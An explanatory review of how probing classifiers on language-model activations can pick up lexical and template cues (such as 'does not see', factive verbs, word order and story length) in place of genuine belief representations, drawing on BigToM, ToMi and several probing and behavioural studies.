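# Lexical shortcuts and dataset confounds in probing for theory-of-mind representations

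## What a probe for beliefs is and how one is built

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, including beliefs one does not share. Psychologists have tested for it since the 1980s with false-belief stories, in which a character misses a change and so holds an outdated belief. In the best-known story, the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that Sally didn't see the move expects her to look in the basket. Younger children tend to point to the box, where the marble is.

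The same test is harder to interpret with language models. The story, or one much like it, may have been in a model's training data, and early models that passed often failed after trivial changes to the wording. Some researchers therefore study a model's internals instead of its answers. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, and these vectors are its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from the activations. If the label is "this statement is true according to Sally", and the probe predicts it well for new stories, the model may represent what Sally believes.

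That conclusion may be wrong, because the probe can also succeed by detecting a surface cue. A surface cue is a property of a text's wording, order or form, such as the word "not" or the object mentioned last, that one can detect without working out anyone's mental state. If a surface cue matches the label throughout a dataset, it is a confound, and accuracy on that dataset can't show whether the probe detects the cue or the mental state. A probe that relies on a confound has learned a shortcut, a rule that fails on texts where the cue no longer matches the mental state.

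### The classifier

Probing is older than its use on beliefs. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to recover grammatical and semantic properties. The simplest and most common kind is the linear probe. For a label with two values, it is ordinary logistic regression:

ŷ = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is a vector of activations, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that ŷ serves as the probability that the label is "true". Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss over N labelled examples,

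L = −(1/N) Σ [ y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) ],

which punishes confident mistakes most heavily. The language model itself stays frozen. Geometrically, the probe looks for a flat boundary with the "true" examples on one side and the "false" ones on the other, and where it finds one, researchers call the label linearly decodable. They then measure accuracy on examples outside the training set. With two equally frequent labels, guessing gives 50%.

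In Belinkov's formal treatment, a probe's accuracy depends on the probe, the language model, the model's training data, and the dataset the researcher built for probing, so it is not a fact about the model alone. He also observes that the influence of the probing dataset has received little study. When the probe is for beliefs, that dataset consists of stories that someone wrote.

### Noor and the milk pitcher

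Many of the stories in this field come from BigToM, a benchmark that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) generated from a causal template in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. The template lists the elements of a false-belief story: a context, a character's desire, an action, the resulting belief, an event that changes the world, and the character's perception of that event. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each element, and the researchers combined different sentences into stories for different conditions. The 200 filled-in templates and 25 conditions produced 5,000 test items. The condition determines the correct answer, so nobody has to label the stories by hand, but the labels can be wrong where GPT-4 didn't follow the template. Two of the researchers checked 100 templates. One judged that about 92% followed the assigned structure, and the other about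 96%.

In one of the stories, a barista named Noor wants to make a cappuccino with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy, a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The true-belief version ends with "Noor sees her coworker swapping the milk", and the false-belief version ends with "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk". The rest of the story is the same, word for word.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) adapted these stories for probing in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. They replaced BigToM's two-option question with two statements, "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and paired each statement with each version of the story. They left out the optional sentence revealing Noor's initial belief. Each pair received a protagonist label, which records whether the statement is true according to the main character,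 and an oracle label, which records whether it is true in the story's world.

| Last sentence of the story | Statement: the pitcher contains | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | true | true |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | false | false |
| Noor does not see the swap | almond milk | false | true |
| Noor does not see the swap | oat milk | true | false |

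The last sentence changes the protagonist label but not the oracle label, since the pitcher holds almond milk whether or not Noor was looking. The table is also balanced, with each label "true" in two of the four rows and the two labels agreeing in two. A probe that had picked up only the state of the world would therefore get the protagonist label right half the time, no better than chance. Accuracy well above 50% on that label must depend on something more than the state of the world.

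### Probing Mistral-7B

Zhu and colleagues ran their main experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters introduced in *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023). They gave it each pair of story and statement as plain text, with no question or instruction. They then recorded the activations of its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The model has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

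They took each head's activations at the final token only. A model of this type works from left to right, so the activations at a given token can reflect what came before it but nothing that comes after. The end of the statement is the first point at which the model has processed everything that the label depends on. For every head they then trained one logistic probe on the protagonist label and another on the oracle label, and checked both on validation examples. (They also tried a four-way probe for the two labels together, and a non-linear one.)

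Probes on many heads recovered the oracle label accurately. These heads were spread over many layers, though not the first few, and the most accurate were in the middle of the network. Probes for the protagonist label did no better than guessing on most heads, but their validation accuracy exceeded 80% on one group of heads in the middle layers. Zhu and colleagues concluded that this group implicitly encodes the belief status of other agents.

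In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random splits of the data and averaged the results. The best head for the oracle label reached 97.8%. The best for the protagonist label reached 78.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 77.4% to 79.2%, and all ten of the top heads for that label were in a single layer. These averages are more reliable than results from one split, where the best of 1,024 heads will have scored highest partly by luck. Zhu and colleagues also tested the top heads against a baseline of 75%, with a correction for multiple comparisons, and found all ten significantly above it. However, the 100 splits reshuffle the same stories, so they are not independent samples. Even a flawless significance test would show only that the score is not luck, not what the probe picks up.

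When Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B the corresponding BigToM questions, it answered 95% correctly in the true-belief condition and 33% in the false-belief condition, where it mostly answered as if Noor knew about the swap. Yet the probe on the best protagonist head was right on 76.2% of the false-belief examples. Perhaps the model represents Noor's belief but doesn't use it when answering, or perhaps the probe was detecting something else. Zhu and colleagues suggest something close to the first explanation, attributing the wrong answers to internal representations biased towards the oracle.

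These early results, from 2024, come from a model that was small even then. GPT-4 answered 99% and 98% of the same two kinds of question correctly. *Video-Only ToM* (2026), a study of models that process video as well as text, uses the same method, fitting a separate logistic probe to each attention head to find the heads most sensitive to a theory-of-mind task.

### Three explanations of a high score

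When a probe predicts the protagonist label well, researchers hope it is because the model represents the protagonist's mental state. In this example, that would mean the model has computed that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, and the probe detects the result in the model's activations.

A second possibility is that the model represents a surface cue that correlates with the label. The Noor story mentions almond milk last, and the statement that is true of the world is the one that names almond milk. A probe for the oracle label could therefore score perfectly on this story by detecting whether the statement names the last-mentioned milk, even if the model did not represent what was in the pitcher. No single cue predicts the protagonist label, but the words "does not see" appear in exactly those stories where the two labels disagree, so they could help a probe predict it. In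 such cases the probe detects information that is in the activations but is not a belief.

A probe can use cues that merely correlate with a concept even when the activations represent the concept itself. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for the most favourable case, in which the activations divide into one part that changes with the concept and another that only correlates with it, and the first part alone is enough to classify every training example correctly. Suppose a linear probe is trained to maximise its margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. If the correlated part also sorts those nearest examples correctly, the probe will give it some weight. Tilting the boundary slightly towards the correlated part moves it further from the nearest examples, and a small enough tilt keeps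 all the other examples outside the original margin. Logistic regression tends to the same solution when it trains for long enough on data that a flat boundary can separate.

So the first two explanations can both be true. A probe may rely partly on a representation of Noor's belief and partly on the wording, and we can't tell from its accuracy how much it relies on each. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict a concept but aren't necessary to it.

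The remaining explanation is that the probe learned the task itself. Activations preserve much of the text that produced them. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve all of it, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The probe might compute the belief from the words, or memorise which words went with which label. In either case, its score is no evidence that the model had learned the task.

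The second and third explanations need different checks, which are easy to confuse. Hewitt and Liang tested how much a probe can learn by itself by training it on a control task with random labels. A probe that does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one is suspect. But a probe that reads a surface cue passes this check easily, because the cue correlates with the real labels and not with the random ones. Its accuracy is high on the real task and low on the control, just as it would be if the model represented the belief. Exposing a cue requires measuring how well the cue alone predicts the labels, or rewriting the stories so that the two no longer correlate.

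Published guidance differs on which controls a probe needs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), warns that a probe may work by detecting spuriously correlated features. It recommends control tasks to distinguish this from genuine decodability, and takes a large gap between real and control accuracy to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That inference addresses the third explanation but not the second. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) is stricter. It deals with detecting test questions that have leaked into a model's training data, where a probe has to separate two sets of texts and will use any difference that separates them. It therefore asks for both a control with randomised labels and the strongest classifier that anyone can build from the surface differences alone.

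### What an error would cost

Results like those on Mistral-7B already appear in teaching material. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the experiment of Zhu and colleagues and interprets the result as "meaning that the model keeps the two perspectives apart". It also mentions a follow-up by Bortoletto and colleagues on further models. The book warns that a powerful probe may learn the task itself, and that a model may never use what a probe can decode. However, it discusses surface heuristics only as a weakness of behavioural tests, where the model answers questions, and not as a possible explanation for probe results.

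Zhu and colleagues also pushed the model's activations along a direction they had found by probing, and its answers to false-belief questions improved. This is evidence that the model uses the information along that direction. It does not show what that information is, since a direction that mixes belief with wording could also change the answers.

The difference matters most to someone who wants to audit what a model represents about people. For example, a bank might want to know whether its assistant represents what customers have failed to notice, such as a fee in the small print. An auditor could train a probe on stories like Noor's, get a high score, and then run the probe on real conversations. If the probe depends on phrases like "does not see", it will flag a customer who writes that she does not see the login button, but miss one whose questions make it obvious that he has overlooked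 the fee. The auditor would then attribute representations to the model that it lacks and overlook some that it has, and couldn't detect either error from the high score on the stories.

Something similar happened with a probe that Braun discusses, which other researchers had trained to detect whether a model had seen a given text in training. The probe scored 69.8 on a standard benchmark, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But the benchmark's "seen" and "unseen" texts came from different periods, and a classifier with no access to the model could tell them apart by topic and style. The probe scored 54.0 and 51.9 on another test, where the two sets came from the same source and period and the researchers knew that the model had trained on one of them.

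Barez and colleagues argue that a probe need not understand hidden dangerous behaviour to flag it, and they count auditing for sensitive information among the proper uses of probing. For an alarm, a correlated signal may be good enough, provided it stays correlated wherever the alarm is used. It is not enough for an auditor who wants to act on the finding. Suppose the bank tries to delete the model's information about customers' blind spots by removing the direction that the probe identified. Kumar and colleagues show how this can go wrong when the probe has mixed the concept with something else. In one of their examples, a classifier predicts people's professions without using their gender. A probe for gender, trained on data in which gender and profession correlate, finds a direction that mixes the two, and removing that direction makes the classifier's predictions depend on gender for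 the first time.

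## Mental-state verbs and perception words as cues

A surface cue can be a single word. In Noor's story, the word "not" appears only in the version where she misses the swap. Mental-state verbs can also reveal the label, because "knows" implies that the belief is true and "thinks" does not.

### Factive and non-factive verbs

A verb is factive if a sentence containing it implies that the clause after it is true. If Noor knows that the pitcher contains almond milk, then it does. "Notice" is also factive, and so is "see" in "Noor sees that the milk has changed". Verbs such as "think", "believe" and "assume" are non-factive, so Noor can think that the pitcher contains almond milk whether or not it does.

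Linguists test for this with negation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) explains, a factive verb's implication usually survives when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. "Noor doesn't know that the pitcher contains almond milk" still implies that it does. The test has exceptions, mostly in the first person. Someone who says "I don't know that he is alive" is expressing doubt about whether he is.

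For the statement "The pitcher contains almond milk", one sentence about Noor can therefore settle one label or both:

| Sentence in the story | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|
| Noor knows that the pitcher contains almond milk | true | true |
| Noor doesn't know that the pitcher contains almond milk | not true | true |
| Noor thinks that the pitcher contains almond milk | true | open |
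| Noor doesn't think that the pitcher contains almond milk | false | open |

"Open" is slightly inaccurate for the third row because, as Sander (2025) points out in *A Puzzle About Anti-Factives*, people often understand "believes" as "believes, but doesn't know". Some languages also have anti-factive verbs, which imply that the belief is false. Sander's main example is the German "wähnen" as writers used it around 1890. He also cites evidence that Chinese children do better on false-belief tasks when the experimenter uses an anti-factive verb rather than a neutral one. The verb gave those children part of the answer they were supposed to work out from the story.

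### How a detector for one word can score 91%

Imagine a dataset of 100 stories like Noor's. In each one something changes, and in half of them the main character misses the change. Each story comes with a single statement describing the world after the change, so the protagonist label is "true" if the character is aware of the change and "false" if not. The writers mostly used "does not see" or "did not notice" for the unaware characters, but not always:

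| | Story contains "not" | Story does not contain "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Character is aware (label "true") | 4 | 46 |
| Character is unaware (label "false") | 45 | 5 |

A detector that labels a story "false" if it contains "not" and "true" otherwise is right on 45 + 46 = 91 stories. Logistic regression finds the same rule. Let x be 1 if the story contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't. The best fit has b = ln(46/5) ≈ 2.22 and w = ln(4/45) − ln(46/5) ≈ −4.64, which gives a 90% probability of "true" without the word and 8% with it. The detector fails on the other nine stories, such as one where the character is in the storeroom during the change and one where she sees everything but "does not take sugar". These are the stories where the presence of "not" doesn't match the character's belief, but nine errors in a hundred could pass for ordinary noise. A classifier that weighs every word in a story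 can combine many such cues.

Pairing each story with two statements, as Zhu and colleagues did, lowers this detector's score to 50%, because it gives the same answer for both statements and one of those answers is always wrong. But the pairing removes the shortcut only for the protagonist label. If the researcher asks instead whether the character has a false belief, the detector scores 91% again.

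### "Thinks" and "looks for" in 41 models

In real text, the choice of verb tends to vary with what the character knows. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, varied the two independently. In one passage, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. David is away when she moves it in the false-belief version and present in the true-belief version. The passage ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David looks for the wine in the", and the model has to supply the next word. Trott and colleagues also varied which location the passage mentioned first and which it mentioned last. Each of these four factors had two values, which gave 16 versions of each of the 12 scenarios, or 192 passages. Because the design includes every combination, neither the verb nor the order of the locations predicts what David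 knows.

For each passage they computed the log odds, ln p(start) − ln p(end), where p(start) and p(end) are the probabilities that a model gives to the original and new locations. A positive value means that the model gives the garage the higher probability. They ran 41 open-weight models from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5) and compared them with 613 people, who had each completed one passage in an earlier experiment.

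In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended significantly on whether the character had been present, after correction for multiple tests, and always in the right direction. The best models chose the right location for 74.5% of passages and the average model for 56.4%, compared with about 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Trott and colleagues then tested whether a model's log odds could fully account for the human answers. For every model, adding the character's presence or absence still improved the prediction.

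Both models and people favoured the original location more with "thinks" than with "looks for". That location is the right answer if David was away and the wrong one if he was there, so "thinks" pushed them towards attributing a false belief regardless of what David had seen. The effect varied widely between models and was reversed in some, but it was stronger on average in larger ones. The human effect was at the 49th percentile of the model range.

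Trott and colleagues use this contrast to argue that word statistics could in principle explain the verb effect, but not the full effect of the character's knowledge. If people often write "X thinks P" when P is doubtful or false, a model that has also learned how likely P is to be true can learn the association from text. To track what David knows, a reader may need something more like a representation of the situation, including who was in the room when the wine moved. The effect of the character's knowledge was larger in humans than in any language model they tested.

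The first half of this argument has a gap because no passage contained "knows". The experiment compared a verb of thinking with a verb of searching, so the difference between reporting a thought and reporting an action might explain the result as well as non-factivity does. The second half depends on which models they tested. They left out closed models, whose makers don't disclose how they trained them, and the largest model in the main sample had 32 billion parameters. Seven larger open models in an appendix scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on a simpler task about who saw what. So the shortfall may be a limit of the models tested rather than of learning from text.

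Trott and colleagues measured outputs, not activations, but their result also has a consequence for probes. A model computes its next-word probabilities from the activations at the last token, so if changing the verb changes the probabilities, it must also change those activations. A probe could in principle detect the difference, but whether it learns to do so depends on the training data. Detecting the verb would not help a probe classify the crossed passages, because the verb alone does not predict David's knowledge, but it would help if the probe were trained on stories in which ignorant characters "think" and informed ones "know".

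The other 27 models may still represent what David knows, since a model may not use everything it represents when it answers, as with Mistral-7B.

### Beliefs that the text states

The reader has to infer David's belief from what he saw. Other datasets state the belief, as in "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk". Psychologists draw the same distinction. In *Epistemology for Beginners*, a study of two- to five-year-olds, the experimenter told the children where a puppet believed a coin to be and added that the puppet was mistaken. In a standard false-belief task, children instead have to work out the belief from cues such as what a character saw.

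When a story states a belief outright, a probe can succeed just by detecting whether the test statement matches the clause after "Noor believes that". Such a probe detects reported speech, in the broad sense of a clause that the text attributes to someone, so "Noor said that" or "Noor wrote that" would produce the same match. Suppose Noor sees the swap but tells a customer that the pitcher contains oat milk. A probe for reported speech would mark "The pitcher contains oat milk" as true according to Noor, although she knows it is false. This error wouldn't show up in stories where everyone says what they believe.

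Language models do not always recognise beliefs that are stated outright. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks about facts, beliefs and knowledge. One task has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, so a program could get every question right by comparing the two sentences, but the models often got it wrong when X was false. The later journal version covered 24 models. According to a Nature Asia press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), those released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that"), the reduction was only 1.6%.

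The choice of verb also affects accuracy. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) replaced "believe" with 18 other expressions and tested 10 open-weight models. With "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap was 28 points with "believe" and reversed to −14 with "I seriously doubt". Nguyen and Salim argue that models check whether the claim is true instead of reporting what the user believes. This fits the reversal, since it is correct to doubt a false claim. When they told the models that the task was not fact-checking, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for the group of verbs that includes "believe" and "think".

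So the models could usually report the belief but often answered a different question. Activations near the answer may therefore reflect both the truth of the claim and the user's attitude to it, in a mixture that varies with the verb. A probe trained only on "believes" may learn the mixture specific to that verb.

### Belief heads

Recent claims about "belief heads" are also based on stated beliefs. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that runs interpretability experiments by itself. The system compared two kinds of prompt, both of which begin by stating a character's false belief, such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles". One continues "In reality, the final is held in", and the correct completion is New Jersey. The other continues "James thinks the final is held in", and the correct completion is Los Angeles.

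In Pythia-1B, the system found a single attention head that mattered for the question about James. Setting its output to zero cut accuracy on that question from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the question about reality stayed at 71%. Zeroing three other heads cut accuracy on the reality question from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the James question to 100%. Zeroing random heads made little difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that models develop separate heads for the two questions, and they found similar heads in the OLMo family.

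These experiments show more than a probe could because they measure the effect of changing the model. But the answer to the question about James is always a place the prompt just named, so a model can get it right by copying. The figures fit this simpler account well. Without the three heads, Pythia-1B behaves almost like a model that repeats whatever place the prompt mentioned. Copying in this way always gives the right answer about James's belief but mostly gives the wrong answer about the world. The heads may regulate the choice between copying from the prompt and recalling a fact. All the belief prompts state James's belief outright, and prompts that required the model to infer it would help distinguish the two accounts.

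Copying does not fully explain larger models' answers. On a multiple-choice version, GPT-5.4 correctly answered every question about reality but only 49.3% of the questions about the stated belief.

The same project contains a probe with an obvious lexical confound. Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network on Pythia's activations to sort prompts into three types: plain factual questions, questions about reality after a stated belief, and questions about the belief itself. They tested it on facts it had not seen in training, but this doesn't remove the confound, because "In reality" still marks the second type and "thinks" the third. The confound hardly matters for their purpose, since they used the probe only to decide which heads to amplify, and the method raised Pythia-1B's accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. But it would seriously weaken any claim that the probe's success shows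 that the model represents beliefs.

### Do stated and inferred beliefs share a representation?

A probe trained on stated beliefs might still find something useful if the model represented stated and inferred beliefs in the same way. Steele and colleagues looked for such overlap. Their stated beliefs took the form "Anna believes the cup is blue", while the inferred ones came from stories in which Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. Adding a clause about who saw what to a stated belief changed none of that model's answers and only 5% of Mistral-7B's. Answers about the two kinds of belief therefore depend on different parts of the text.

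The models' representations of the two kinds of belief nevertheless overlapped. Steele and colleagues searched for a small set of directions in the activations that controls the model's answer. Copying the activations along these directions from a "red" text into a "blue" one changes the answer to red. In models without instruction tuning, directions found with one kind of belief controlled answers about the other kind 74–97% as well as they controlled answers about the first.

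This is the best evidence that work on stated beliefs can apply to inferred ones, but it is not evidence that the two share a representation of belief. The directions that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the cup's real colour, with an effect roughly 90% as large. The two kinds of belief seem to share a place for the colour that doesn't mark whether it is the real colour or the one Anna believes the cup to be.

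Steele and colleagues also trained a linear probe to distinguish colour words in belief clauses from those in clauses about reality. It was perfectly accurate at every layer. Perfect accuracy after only one layer suggests that the probe needed little beyond the neighbouring words, "believes" in one case and "in reality" in the other. The model's choice between belief and reality depended on different directions, at the end of the question, which still worked when "reckons" replaced "believes".

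### When "did not see" is good evidence

One objection to treating "does not see" as a mere cue is that people rely on it too. A person who reads that Noor did not see the swap uses those words to work out what she believes, so it would be odd to credit the person for this but fault the model.

The objection is right that there's nothing wrong with using the words. What matters is the rule that uses them. One possible rule is that a character has a false belief if the story contains "does not see". Another is that a character believes whatever she last had evidence for. Both give the right answer for the two original versions of Noor's story, but they disagree about others:

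| What happens in the story | Noor's belief by the word rule | Noor's belief by the evidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Noor does not see the swap | oat milk | oat milk |
| Noor is in the storeroom during the swap | almond milk | oat milk |
| Noor does not see the swap, but her coworker tells her about it | oat milk | almond milk |
| Noor does not see a customer wave, but she sees the swap | oat milk | almond milk |

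The word rule is a shortcut, and it fails in the last three rows. The evidence rule is sound inference. It treats "does not see" as a reason to think that Noor kept her earlier belief, and it also accounts for what she didn't see and what she learned afterwards.

Developmental psychologists have long argued about a rule that lies between these two. According to the perceptual access hypothesis, explained in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, young children reason that a character who didn't see the move doesn't know where the object is and will therefore look in the wrong place, so they pass the false-belief test without attributing any belief. The rule gives the wrong answer when someone misses an event but still has a true belief, for example because nothing moved while she was out of the room. In *True or False*, Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues predicted that four- and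 five-year-olds would fail true-belief tasks that three-year-olds pass by simply pointing to where things are. The first of their three studies, which together tested 188 children, found this pattern on two different tasks.

Fabricius's opponents accept that children who have just mastered the false-belief test start to fail true-belief tasks. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a reply to Fabricius, argues that these children do understand beliefs and that the trivial test questions confuse them. Psychologists still disagree about these children even though they can question and observe them, so a high probe score on the same kind of story is unlikely to settle whether a model understands beliefs.

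The perceptual access rule is hard to detect in stories like Noor's because they offer only two options. If Noor is wrong about what is in the pitcher, oat milk is the only answer left. If the story included a third milk, knowing that she is wrong would leave two candidates, and only a reader who had kept track of what Noor poured could choose between them.

Even if a model follows the evidence rule, a probe may detect only the words "does not see" and not the belief the model inferred from them. Such a probe would give the same result as one that detects the belief on the first row of the table, but a different result on the second, where Noor is in the storeroom and the words never appear.

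## Story templates, word order and narrative position

Deleting every "does not see" from a dataset would still leave cues in how the stories are arranged. Most false-belief stories for language models come from templates, which fix the number of sentences, the order of events and which location comes first. If any of these correlates with the label, a probe can succeed by detecting the story's form.

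### A Sally–Anne template

Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) published a clear example in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*. Their stories imitate bAbI, a set of toy reading tasks from Facebook in which a small grammar generates all the text. There are three types of story:

- True belief (four sentences): Anne enters the kitchen, Sally enters it too, the milk is in the fridge, and Anne moves it to the pantry. Each of these facts has its own sentence.
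- False belief (five sentences): the same, but with "Sally exited the kitchen" just before the move.
- Second-order false belief (seven sentences): the false-belief story, followed by "Anne exited the kitchen. Sally entered the kitchen."

In the seven-sentence story, Sally comes back and sees the milk in the pantry, since in this dataset anyone who enters a room sees where everything is. Anne has left and doesn't know this, so she has a false belief about what Sally believes. Each type of story comes with the same four questions:

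| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

The original location always comes first in the text and the new one last. A few fixed rules are therefore enough to answer everything. The next table gives the number of story types, out of three, for which each rule is right:

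| Rule | Beginning | Really | Sally will look | Anne thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the first-mentioned location | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Always name the last-mentioned location | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Name the first if the story has five sentences, otherwise the last | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Name the last if the story has four sentences, otherwise the first | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For each question, one of these rules gives the right answer every time, although none of them depends on who saw what. A classifier can also tell the story types apart without counting sentences, because the question begins at the 22nd word in a true-belief item, the 26th in a false-belief item and the 34th in a second-order item. Language models encode token positions, so a probe that reads the activations at a fixed point in the question might identify the story type from position alone. The wording of the questions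 is just as regular. In ToMi, a later dataset of the same kind, the character's name is always the third word of the question, and *Think Twice* (2023) uses this to extract the name automatically.

How often a story mentions each option can also be a cue. The story about Noor, the barista, mentions oat milk three times and almond milk once. A probe for the oracle label could classify statements about this story correctly by checking whether they name the milk mentioned less often.

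### What early networks learned from the template

Nematzadeh and colleagues tried to avoid cues by letting characters see into every container, so that no story would need a telltale sentence such as "Sally looks inside the pantry". The stories still differed in their number of sentences.

One study trained four question-answering neural networks, all much simpler than today's language models. On stories with a single episode, the best version of each network answered every question correctly. When unrelated sentences were inserted into the test stories, with a 10% chance before each sentence, accuracy fell to between 88% and 96%. On longer stories with several episodes, the best network fell from 94% to 77%. Unrelated sentences lengthen a story without changing anyone's beliefs, so networks that relied on the template would be expected to get worse. The result is not conclusive, because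 the training stories contained no such sentences and the networks may simply have handled unfamiliar input badly.

In another of their experiments, one network kept failing on the question of where Sally will look. The researchers changed the training data so that the answer was "fridge" in both false-belief stories, which is wrong for the seven-sentence story because Sally has just seen the milk in the pantry. The network then learned the task almost perfectly. The false account of Sally's beliefs was easier to learn than the true one, presumably because it only requires telling stories with an exit from stories without one.

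### ToMi and the regularities that remained

Le, Boureau and Nickel tried to remove such regularities in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (2019), which introduced ToMi. They replaced the fixed templates with a generator that makes random choices. In its simplest stories, Anne's move and Sally's exit come in random order:

- "Anne moved the milk to the pantry. Sally exited the kitchen." Sally knows about the move.
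- "Sally exited the kitchen. Anne moved the milk to the pantry." Sally does not know.

Both stories have five sentences and exactly the same words, so neither length nor vocabulary can distinguish them. The generator also varies which character enters first and whether Sally comes back or goes to another room. It inserts up to four distractor sentences, in which a third character enters or leaves, or someone loves or hates an object. Finally, it discards surplus stories so that the three types are equally common.

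Some regularities remain. In the five-sentence stories, Sally has a false belief if the story ends with the move and a true one if it ends with her exit. Someone who follows the plot also uses the order of events, but a probe might detect only the verb in the last sentence. A distractor at the end hides this cue, but many stories don't end with one. Length is also still informative, because a second-order false belief requires enough entrances and exits that the story must have at least seven sentences. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) points out that ToMi builds its stories from six types of sentence in a finite list of orderings. A test story with new names and objects may therefore have the same structure as many training stories.

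Zhu and colleagues also trained probes on ToMi, in a format that may have strengthened the length cue. The example in their appendix numbers every sentence, from "1 Evelyn entered the cellar" to "8 The envelope is in the cellar", so the last numeral gives the length of the story.

### Recency and order of mention

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* by Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) compared ToMi with ToM-k, a simpler set of stories in which the main character always has a false belief. They rewrote 30 ToMi stories as fill-in-the-blank items to match ToM-k's format. GPT-4 scored 87% on ToM-k but only 52% on the ToMi items, even without the second-order questions. They concluded that the models recognised the pattern of the Sally–Anne story rather than working out what the characters thought.

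The high score on ToM-k is weak evidence of understanding, because the outdated answer to a belief question is always right in that dataset. The low score on ToMi is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. ToMi also has distractors and true beliefs, and it includes questions about memory and reality.

Shapira and colleagues also suggested that models might have done well on true-belief items because of recency bias, a preference for whatever the text mentioned last. In most templates the last-mentioned option is also the real state of the world, so we can't use these templates to tell whether a model that favours it is biased towards recent words or towards reality.

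Trott and colleagues compared "thinks" with "looks for" using passages about David's wine that balance the order in which the two locations are mentioned. In one version David "stores the wine in the garage and grabs a drink from the fridge", while in another he gets the drink first. Marta moves the wine either "out of the garage and into the fridge" or "into the fridge from the garage". Always choosing the first-mentioned or last-mentioned location therefore scores exactly 50%.

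In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave these passages to models at successive stages of training. When the passage ended with David going to get the wine, Olmo 2 13B chose the right location for 78% of true-belief passages but only 30% of false-belief ones, averaged over the first stage of training. Recency of mention can't explain this gap, because the order of mention was balanced in both conditions. The model seems to have favoured the place where the wine really was, or perhaps the destination of the last movement. By the end of that stage, its accuracy on the false-belief passages was slightly above chance.

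Order may still have an effect. Rivière and colleagues included order of mention in a statistical analysis of a related test, but they don't report an estimate of its influence. Their result shows that a bias towards reality can exist without a recency cue, but it doesn't show how much the cue would add in a dataset that kept it.

### Questions with a simpler way to the answer

A question can also be too easy because a simpler question has the same answer. In the five-sentence milk story, Sally will look in the fridge, and Anne thinks Sally will look there. A model that works out only what Sally believes gets both questions right.

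You, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, using questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. They call a question shortcut-solvable if its correct answer is the same as at least one of the following:

- the answer to a shorter version that keeps only the first part of the chain, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is
- what the first or last person in the chain believes
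- the real location of the object

All other questions are shortcut-resistant. They tested two open-weight models, without step-by-step reasoning, on questions with two to five levels of belief:

| Model | Shortcut-solvable | Shortcut-resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 64% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56% | 10% |

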